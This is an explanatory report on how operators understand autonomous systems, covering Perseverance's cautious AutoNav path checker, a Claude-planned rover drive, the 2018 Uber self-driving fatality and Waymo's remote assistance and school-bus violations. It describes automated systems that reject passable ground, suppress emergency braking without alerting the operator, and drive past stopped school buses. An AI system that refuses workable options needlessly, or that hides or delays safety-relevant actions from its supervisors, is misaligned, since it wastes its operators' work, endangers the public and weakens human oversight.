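Otsu and colleagues compared the old method with the ACE planner in simulation on 80 rock-strewn terrains, with a goal 20 metres away. Where rocks covered 10 per cent of the ground, a version of the old method reached the goal in 40 per cent of runs, and at 15 per cent it never did. The ACE planner succeeded in at least 95 per cent of runs up to 15 per cent rock cover, but far less often at 20 per cent. A third planner, which knew the rover's exact pose, always reached the goal. The planners differed only in their safety check, so every failure of the ACE planner was due to its caution. At 20 per cent rock cover, the ACE planner's paths were also 33 per cent longer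 than a straight line, compared with 3 per cent for the planner that knew the exact pose.

Most of Jezero Crater has less than 15 per cent rock cover, and the researchers expected the rover to find a way around denser patches. The simulations do not include steep or undulating ground, where the researchers acknowledge ACE becomes overly conservative.

The guarantee that ACE never passes an unsafe path also depends on an accurate height map. In a test on Earth, a smaller rover called Athena drove 130 metres, and its true pose was within the computed limits in 98.74 per cent of samples. The worst errors, about 3 degrees of tilt and 1.2 centimetres of clearance, came from the stereo cameras. Widening each wheel's height range by 15 millimetres at both ends removed all the violations but caused more false alarms. In the example above, the same margin would reduce the computed clearance from 16.8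 to 14.2 centimetres.

AutoNav analyses the shape of the ground, and NASA explains that it does not detect hazards such as sand by itself, so mission planners have to mark these areas as "keep-out zones". An operator who has seen AutoNav reject one passable rock field after another might reasonably think it is cautious about every hazard, and would then overtrust it on smooth, soft sand.

### Faster ranking with the same safety check

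The rover uses some of its computing time to run ACE on paths that are bound to fail. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Toupet and Ono, 2020) describes two ways to rank candidate paths better before ACE checks them. One uses a learned model to predict from the height map which areas ACE will reject. In simulation, better ranking could significantly reduce the number of ACE checks and the average computing time. The simulated rover also took more direct paths and reached its goal at least as often as before.

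ACE still makes the final check, so a wrong prediction wastes time but does not let an unsafe path through. For the same reason, the learned model cannot get the path between the two rocks approved. It is trained to predict what ACE will reject, including the false alarms, so an operator cannot use its predictions to judge whether the ground is passable.

### What operators see after a refusal

Most of ACE's rejections never appear as faults. If ACE rejects the first path on the list and accepts the fourth, for example, the rover takes a slightly longer route. Operators learn of a rejection directly only when ENav finds no acceptable path and the rover stops.

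*Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes how, at the start of each planning shift on Earth, an analyst reviews the new data and decides whether it is safe to continue driving. Fault reports and images of the rover's surroundings arrive first, and the final height map usually arrives in time too. The map that shows which areas AutoNav penalized, and why, has a lower priority and is less likely to arrive before the next plan is due. Most of the images that AutoNav used while driving have the lowest priority, although after certain faults the rover automatically sends the last few pairs. The operators may therefore know that the rover stopped before they have the best evidence of why.

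AutoNav can fail to find a safe path for reasons other than impassable ground and loose limits. Sand can leave gaps in the height map, and AutoNav does not drive into ground it cannot map. On sol 385 (a sol is a Martian day), the cause was uncertainty about the rover's position. Mission planners had marked keep-out zones along two crater rims, with a narrow corridor between them. The error in the rover's estimated position can grow as it drives, so AutoNav widens the zones to allow for it. The rover had driven about 470 metres in three sols when it stopped and reported no safe path. If the error were 3 per cent of that distance, it would add 14 metres to the edge of each zone and close a 28-metre gap.

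The operators had expected this. They confirmed from the cost map that the zones blocked the way, then used new images to correct the position and check where the rims were. The rover then drove through the corridor and covered 245 metres the next sol. A less informed operator could have concluded from the same report that the corridor was too rough.

Operators can test whether ACE was too strict by running the full calculation that the rover cannot. Otsu and colleagues note that mission teams already simulate how a rover will settle on the terrain before they send driving commands. This takes planning time and may mean losing a sol of driving. Without this check, an operator who assumes that every refusal means the ground is impassable will undertrust the rover and send it around terrain it could cross. An operator who has seen several false alarms may start to dismiss refusals, including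 correct ones.

### How planners and rover divide the driving

In a typical plan, mission planners choose the path for up to the first 30 metres, because fresh images show that ground in detail. They then switch on AutoNav and give it waypoints at most about 120 metres apart. On earlier rovers, AutoNav mainly extended human-planned drives by a few tens of metres.

Verma, Maimone and colleagues report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. The previous record for distance evaluated autonomously was 2.4 kilometres, set by the Opportunity rover over 14 years. According to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (2026), by October 2026 Perseverance had used AutoNav for about 90 per cent of its total distance and had driven up to 412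 metres in one sol.

These shares show how much driving the operators delegate, not how well they judge the system. Curiosity had driven only about 6.2 per cent of its distance autonomously by October 2024, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). That need not mean its operators trusted the system too little. Rankin and colleagues attribute its limited use of AutoNav partly to wheel damage and scientific priorities, and autonomous driving on the older rovers could be 4 to 10 times slower.

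A better test of the operators' mental model came in spring 2022, when the team wanted to reach Jezero's river delta quickly. The direct 2.4-kilometre route crossed the rocks and sand of Séítah. The planners expected AutoNav's caution to limit the rover to less than 50 metres on many sols there, so they chose a 4.8-kilometre route on easier ground, where they expected 200 to 250 metres per sol. They forecast 22 drives and needed 24, because of a software reset and a detour for a radar survey. AutoNav planned 94.8 per cent of the distance and only once, on sol 385, reported that it could not find a safe path.

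The forecast was accurate, but it covered ground the planners had picked to suit AutoNav. The rover never took the short route, so their estimate of how badly AutoNav would do there remains untested.

Position uncertainty was the main limit on longer autonomous drives, and the team has since reduced it. Verma describes new software that compares ground images with orbital images so the rover can find its position at the end of a drive. This should make stops like the one on sol 385 rarer, but it does not make ACE's checks for rocks less conservative.

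### Drives planned with a generative AI model

In December 2025 the team also automated part of the mission planners' work. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that Claude, a generative AI model from Anthropic, produced the waypoints for drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route.

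Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, mainly to make sure the instructions were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. Engineers then reviewed the plans and made minor changes. For example, they adjusted the route at a narrow corridor because ground-level images showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly.

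JPL says the model used the same imagery and data as human planners, whereas Anthropic says it had not seen those ground-level images. The difference matters because AutoNav could not catch every mistake in the model's route. It steered around obstacles between waypoints, so it could probably have avoided a rock that the model had missed. It had no comparable protection against sand, and the human reviewers corrected the route where there was sand.

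Two successful drives are very weak evidence of reliability. By the calculation used earlier for gravel crossings, they rule out only failure rates above about 78 per cent. They also tested the model together with its reviewers, rather than the model alone. Anthropic reports the engineers' estimate that the method will halve route-planning time, but it has a commercial interest in that figure and gives no measurements to support it.

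### When space professionals accept autonomy

Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five professionals from different space companies in November 2023 for *Robot, Take the Joystick*. The interviewees accepted autonomy most readily where people could not do the job, for example when signals take an hour to arrive but the operation lasts minutes, or when a fleet is too large to control by hand. Several planned to start new robots under close human control and add autonomy after testing in space. One objected that developing autonomy for a single mission was "spending $100 to save a nickel", while others expected it to pay off over many missions.

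The interviewees did not think human control was always safer. One company let people abort an operation to increase trust in its system, although aborting at the wrong moment could raise the risk. The interviewee who described this said that people in the industry want to feel they can take back control even where this adds no safety, and called their reluctance to give up control "a perception problem, not a technology one". Another interviewee worried about the opposite error, a "false sense of security" about autonomy.

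Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and most of the participants were managers or executives. Smith and colleagues call for more research with operators. Still, the Perseverance team's 2022 decision to take the longer route fits the preference for adding autonomy after testing, since one reason they gave was that AutoNav had already performed well on that kind of terrain.

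## The 2018 Tempe crash and the rules missing from the operator's display

Perseverance can stop whenever its software rejects the ground ahead, because a needless stop on Mars loses little more than time. A car that brakes hard on a public road for an obstacle that isn't there may cause a crash. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing a self-driving car, therefore wrote software that delayed emergency braking until a hazard was more certain. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona.

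CityLab (2019) calls this the first recorded case of an autonomous vehicle killing a pedestrian. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators checked the car's recorded movements against Volvo's recorders, but they relied on data from Uber for the software's labels and predictions.

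### How the software predicted where things would go

The car detected objects with a lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. The perception software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. The prediction software then worked out the object's possible paths from its goal and its tracking history. The goal was what an object of that kind would normally do in that place. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane had the goal of continuing along the lane. The tracking history was the list of places where the sensors had already detected the object.

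NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that when the perception system changed an object's label, the prediction system stopped using that object's tracking history. Marc Green, a human-factors specialist, estimates in *Death By Uber 1* that Herzberg was walking at about 1.9 metres per second. At that speed, she would move almost a metre to the right, towards the car's lane, between two detections half a second apart. If the label changed between them, the software had only one position to use and could not calculate her direction or speed from it.

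The label changed many times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, as the NTSB's timeline shows:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane | None |
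| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software mislabeled her and drew wrong inferences from the labels. Whenever a label lasted long enough to build up some tracking history, the software combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, at right angles to her real path. Whenever the label changed, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

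As a result, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated the pedestrian as a stationary object on the left edge of the lane and planned to pass her on the right. She was walking from left to right, so the planned route went through the space she was about to enter, and three-tenths of a second later the plan no longer worked.

### Three design rules and the reasons for them

The first rule gave no goal to objects labelled "other". The NTSB points out that the software could not predict where an unidentified object was likely to go. It used the object's current position instead, and counted the object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. This is a sensible way to treat a traffic cone or a rubbish bag, and a car that braked for every unidentified object beside the road would make little progress.

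Under the second rule, the software also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, because the design did not account for jaywalking. The NTSB does not record Uber's reason. One plausible reason is that a car would keep slowing for people walking along the pavement if its software predicted that they would all step into the road. The software could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only if it continuously labeled the person a pedestrian, and it never gave Herzberg that label.

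This rule is the hardest of the three to defend. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during tests. Uber had trained them to handle this with motorised dummies on a closed course, even though its software did not allow for jaywalking.

The third rule was action suppression. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the danger remained and braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to the limits. If the collision was no longer avoidable, the car sounded an alert and slowed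 gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since Uber's test vehicles were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves in the 18 months before the crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed hard braking, but sudden stops were unlikely to reduce the number. It accepts that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objects to combining the delay with suppressing hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, because together they removed layers of protection.

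Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. This too was a reasonable solution, but it removed a system that could brake for pedestrians.

### How the rules worked together

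Each rule was safe only if another part of the system worked as needed, and on the evening of the crash none of those parts did. Ignoring jaywalking as a pedestrian's possible goal mattered less if perception kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure a walking speed. Discarding an object's history when its label changed mattered less if labels rarely changed. A one-second delay was tolerable if the operator was already watching the hazard.

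A rough calculation shows that the failure to predict Herzberg's path mattered most. At 44 mph, a car that increases its braking at the maximum rate Uber allowed needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in just over two seconds without braking. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that a bicycle would keep to the next lane. If it had predicted Herzberg's crossing instead, the car could have stopped within its ordinary limits. The situation would not have counted as an emergency, so action suppression would not have begun.

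By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and could not stop in time. If it had braked immediately within the same limits, it would have hit her at between 31 and 35 mph instead of 39 mph. Action suppression therefore made the crash worse, but the software could already no longer avoid it because its earlier predictions were wrong.

### What the operator could see

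Uber had mounted a tablet for the operator over the Volvo's own screen. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress along it, and the operator could note an unusual event or an odd manoeuvre with one or two taps. The NTSB's description of the tablet does not mention object labels, predicted paths or any sign that the software was holding back the brakes.

The only warning was a sound 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on. Published accounts of it vary. METRO Magazine quotes the NTSB's preliminary report, which stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car alerted the operator when action suppression began. The NTSB's final report states that the car gave no alert then, only when the one-second suppression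 period ended.

The car's behaviour could also have misled an attentive operator. The car was due to turn right at the next junction, and 3.6 seconds before impact the software planned to slow down for the turn. The car lost about 1 mph over the next two seconds and nearly 3 mph during the one-second period of action suppression. An operator who felt the car slow might have thought it was responding to the pedestrian.

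### What Uber told its operators

The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes three weeks of training on a test track and public roads. Operators practised responding to jaywalkers, cyclists, animals and drivers who broke the rules. They learned to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. Every shift included a briefing on the latest tests or software upgrades. The report's account of the training and briefings does not mention goals, discarded tracking histories or action suppression.

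The NTSB's final report adds that the second week of training covered "the system's limitations", without listing them. An instructor may have explained the rules, but the reports contain no evidence that Uber told operators about them. After the crash, Uber's internal audit recommended more training to improve operators' overall knowledge of the vehicle and the self-driving system, which suggests that the company found their knowledge lacking. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* reviewed Uber's materials and found it "somewhat unclear" when an operator would need to take control.

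The NTSB ruled out Vasquez's knowledge of the system as a factor in the crash because she had completed her training and knew how the system worked. That conclusion is fair as it applies to engaging the system, knowing when to take over and understanding her duties, but it does not show that she could have predicted how the car would treat a person it kept reclassifying.

Experience on the road could not easily have taught operators the missing rules, and may have misled them. The software could predict a jaywalker's path if the label "pedestrian" stayed the same, so the car may have handled many of the jaywalkers that operators met, though the NTSB does not report how those encounters went. An operator who had seen several such successes would reasonably believe that the car could cope with jaywalkers. But its ability to predict their paths depended on whether the label was stable, which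 nobody in the car could see. The crash also happened well within the operational design domain, which covered speeds up to 45 mph, urban roads and night driving.

Vasquez had driven the 11.2-mile test loop 73 times with the software in control. Even 73 perfect loops would rule out only failure rates above about 4 per cent per loop, by the calculation used earlier for gravel crossings.

### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped the car

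The car came out of a curve beneath an overpass 3.9 seconds before impact. Drivers in a curve tend to look along their own lane, so the NTSB accepts that even an attentive operator might not have noticed Herzberg before then. She was then 74 metres away and had just entered the lane to the left of the car's. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity and stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. From this, the NTSB calculated that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped short of her. Because the operator might have seen her earlier, the NTSB gives a range of 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and respond.

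The figure of 1.9 seconds looks too low. It appears to come from subtracting the stopping time from the time left before impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than a car at constant speed. At that rate of braking, the car needs about 21 metres to stop, which leaves about 53 metres, or more than two and a half seconds, to react. A full stop may not have been necessary. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and automatic braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact avoided her in 17 of them, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo's model assumed ideal sensors, but the timing supports the conclusion that late braking could still have saved her.

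It is less certain how soon an operator would have noticed her. She wore a dark coat, and her bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. She becomes visible on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found it much better lit than the video suggests. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car saw a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. But that officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test doesn't show that an ordinary operator would have seen her from that distance.

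Green objects to measuring Vasquez against a conventional driver. He argues that people respond more slowly when supervising an automated car than when driving, and that the police analysis ignored this. This is a strong argument, because an operator who sees a pedestrian ahead must first decide whether the car is already responding to her, and may wait a moment to find out, while a driver knows that nobody else will brake.

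A correct mental model would have been most useful at this point. An operator who knew that the car might not expect a jaywalker to keep walking, and that it would hold back its brakes in an emergency without warning, would have had no reason to wait. With a foot already over the pedal, that operator would probably have avoided the crash. An attentive operator without that knowledge would also have had a good chance of avoiding it, but with a smaller margin. Knowing the rules would not have helped someone who was not looking at the road, except perhaps by making her less willing to look away.

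### The probable cause and the argument about it

Video from inside the car shows that Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked only afterwards. Records from a streaming service show that her account played a television programme throughout the trip.

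She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its data show no interaction in the last 19 minutes. According to Green, she has also said that she was only listening to the programme and was looking at a second phone, on which she monitored messages from Uber's managers as the test procedure required. Her eyes were off the road whether or not that is true, but if it is, Uber's own procedure drew her attention away.

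The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, and it attributed all three failings to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Elaine Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

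Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants. The NTSB had already found overreliance on automation in two crashes of partly automated consumer cars. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so improving the software can make its supervisor less reliable. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times before the crash.

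In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing a loss of vigilance that dozens of uneventful laps made inevitable, then naming the person who suffered it as the probable cause. He also rejects the term "automation complacency" as folk psychology that puts the fault in the operator's head. He is right that the term describes a lapse without fully explaining it. But boredom on the road that night cannot be the whole explanation, because the programme began playing a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and the video shows Vasquez putting a phone in the console while the car was still in the garage. She did not drift into watching on this lap, though she may have learned on earlier ones that she could get away with it.

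Uber had cameras that could have shown operators using their phones, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported an operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher. Uber therefore knew before the crash that some of its operators were not watching the road.

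In autumn 2017 Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two operators to one, to run more cars. The second operator had used a laptop to follow the car's path and log unusual events, and the tablet made that job simple enough for one person. The NTSB notes that the second operator also kept watch and served as a reminder to the first to pay attention. Green reports that at least one Uber supervisor asked for the second operator back a few days before the crash, because cars with only one operator were often returning with damage. According to Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' task would be.

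An Arizona prosecutor decided in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment.

### What Uber changed, and its simulation of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed all three rules or their effects. The software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, so it could predict a path even for an unknown object. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision. It also quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. By the same rough calculation as before, a car with the new limit that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would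 have hit Herzberg at about 23 mph.

Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority when braking.

Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. It also gave operators new training on the functions and limitations of both Uber's and Volvo's systems. The NTSB does not mention any change to the tablet that would show operators how the software had labelled an object or where it expected the object to go.

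At the NTSB's request, Uber ran sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. The car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided her.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Uber ran the test itself, on an event its engineers had spent months studying, so the test reveals little about how the software would handle a pedestrian it had not seen before. The new version included changes beyond those to the three rules, and it labelled Herzberg correctly from the start. The simulation therefore does not show whether keeping her tracking history would have been enough if the labels had kept changing.

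It also doesn't show how the changes affected false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay braking. Uber reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking after it removed action suppression, but that finding covers only speeds up to 25 mph. At the 45 mph allowed in Tempe, a car has less time to confirm a hazard before it must brake.

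## Waymo's remote assistants and the school bus

Uber's test car gave its operator no sign that the software kept relabelling the pedestrian ahead. By contrast, when the software in a driverless taxi from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, encounters an ambiguous scene, the car sends a question to a remote assistant, so nobody has to spot the problem unprompted. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered incorrectly, and the car drove past while children were boarding.

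### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice but does not steer or brake it. In remote driving, that person operates the controls over a network, so a short delay in the video can cause a crash.

Much of the public information about remote assistants' work comes from an inquiry by US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks with the dispatchers who advise human drivers. If no assistant responds, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

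Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes the process in the company's reply to the inquiry. When a car sends a request, the system assigns it to a free assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant reviews the scene, answers within seconds on average and returns to a pool to wait for another car. The tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car throughout and usually resolves its question before the assistant answers. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars.

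A senior team in the United States handles emergencies. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, who had minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

Advising a car and driving it are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Tesla lets its assistants take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an assistant prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

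Unlike Uber's operators, Waymo's remote assistants don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, but they arrive in the middle of a scene and have only seconds to understand it. Waymo prepares them with lectures on the system's capabilities, simulations based on recorded events and a test for each type of request, and retrains them every six months. It measures them on correctness and handling time, which gives them a reason to be quick. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme's training, procedures and distinction between remote assistance and remote driving, and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best practice. Waymo's summary of the audit includes no figure for how often the assistants' answers are right.

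### The morning of 12 January

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, gives the order of events. At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side. The street had no central divider, and Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

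An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. Once stopped, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus on the eastbound side, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

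The answer was therefore wrong, but the NTSB has not explained why the assistant gave it. Its account does not describe what the assistant's screen showed, or whether the view was live video, a still image or images from several cameras, so any explanation is a guess. The three westbound cars drove between the bus and the Waymo car and may have briefly hidden the signals. Glare could also have spoiled the picture, because the car was facing east on a clear morning about half an hour after sunrise. Or the assistant might have seen other drivers continue past the bus and taken that as a sign that its signals were off.

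The account doesn't give the length of the wait either, though it records that at least one car passed between the question and the answer. It also doesn't establish what triggered the software's question. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted it, but the NTSB reports only that they passed. In January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* gave 12 to 14 months as the expected length of the full investigation, which would put a finding of probable cause in early 2027.

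### What a yes-or-no question leaves out

The question sent to the remote assistant covers both whether the vehicle ahead is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "Yes" means both are true, but an assistant could answer "No" because the vehicle looks like an ordinary bus or because it is a school bus with its lights off. If the interface has no "can't tell" button, an assistant with a poor view might also answer "No" because they see no active signals. The car would receive the same answer in all three cases, though only the first two would justify driving on.

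The assistant can tell from the question that the software has identified a school bus with active signals as a possibility, but not how likely the software rates it or whether the doubt concerns the bus or the lights. Even receiving a question is weak evidence of doubt, because Waymo's cars also request advice in ambiguous scenes when the software could confidently proceed. An assistant who knows this may reasonably treat many questions as routine.

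The wording also leaves out what the car would do after each answer. "Yes" would presumably have kept it waiting for perhaps a minute, while "No" sent it past a bus where a child might step into the road. An assistant who read "If you answer No, the car will pass the bus" would have had a reason to check again before answering.

The chance that a "No" is wrong also depends on the software's own estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software puts the chance of active signals at 90 per cent and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such scenes, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 45 of them. They correctly answer "No" in 95 of the other 100. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or 32 per cent, are wrong. If the software's estimate were 50 per cent, only 5 per cent of the "No" answers would be wrong.

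Software that combined the answer with its own estimate would therefore keep waiting in the first case, or ask a second assistant, while software that treated the answer as final would drive on in both cases. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an answer, and statistical rules for deciding when a robot should ask for help do not specify how it should weigh the response. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's mistakes are independent of the car's. If glare affected the cameras and the assistant relied on the same images, the answer would provide less information than calculated.

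Showing the assistant the software's estimate would be an imperfect remedy, because someone who reads "90 per cent likely" may simply agree, and the company would then lose its independent check. Splitting the question in two, adding a "can't tell" option and stating what the car will do next would avoid that risk.

Some companies already give assistants more information. A car from Motional, another of the seven, sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace. At Zoox, a robotaxi company, assistants can see what the sensors detect and the car's planned actions. This information lets assistants see the consequences of an answer, although neither company has published evidence that it reduces errors.

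### Whether a car can reject bad advice

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, notes that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. It argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim.

Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", whereas Waymo wrote that its system "can" reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. As an example, Waymo described a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Read strictly, Waymo's statement is consistent with what happened in Austin, since a system that can reject advice might not always do so.

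The software's right to reject advice is likely to protect against a bad route much better than against a wrong answer to a factual question. In the example, the car could check the suggested path against its own sensors, which had detected the cyclist. In Austin, the assistant supplied a fact that the software had requested, not a path. The software would have needed good evidence that the signals were active to reject the answer, and with such evidence it would have had little reason to request it. The road ahead may also have been clear, in which case a collision check would not have flagged an illegal manoeuvre.

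Markey also asks in his report whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation, because his complaint about licences concerns Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who need only a local one, and this assistant was in Michigan.

The companies gave Markey's office these figures for one-way delay, known as latency:

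| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 to the assistant, 80 back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Concern about delay is easier to justify for a moving car than for the one in Austin, where both vehicles were stationary and a typical delay of 150 milliseconds would not have affected whether the stop arms were visible. Waymo's point that the car does not depend on assistants to avoid collisions is a good response to this concern. But a frozen picture several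 seconds old could have misled the assistant, and the average delays do not rule that out.

### The recall and the violations after it

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month before the incident. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

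The fault came from an interaction between the prediction and planning layers of Waymo's software. The planning layer had long had a rule for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 left that rule unchanged but changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule then made the car drive on, past the bus's flashing lights and extended stop arm.

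Waymo identified the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault, the last dated 14 November, and reported no collisions. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December. Either the other eight had another cause, or Waymo had failed to connect them with the fault.

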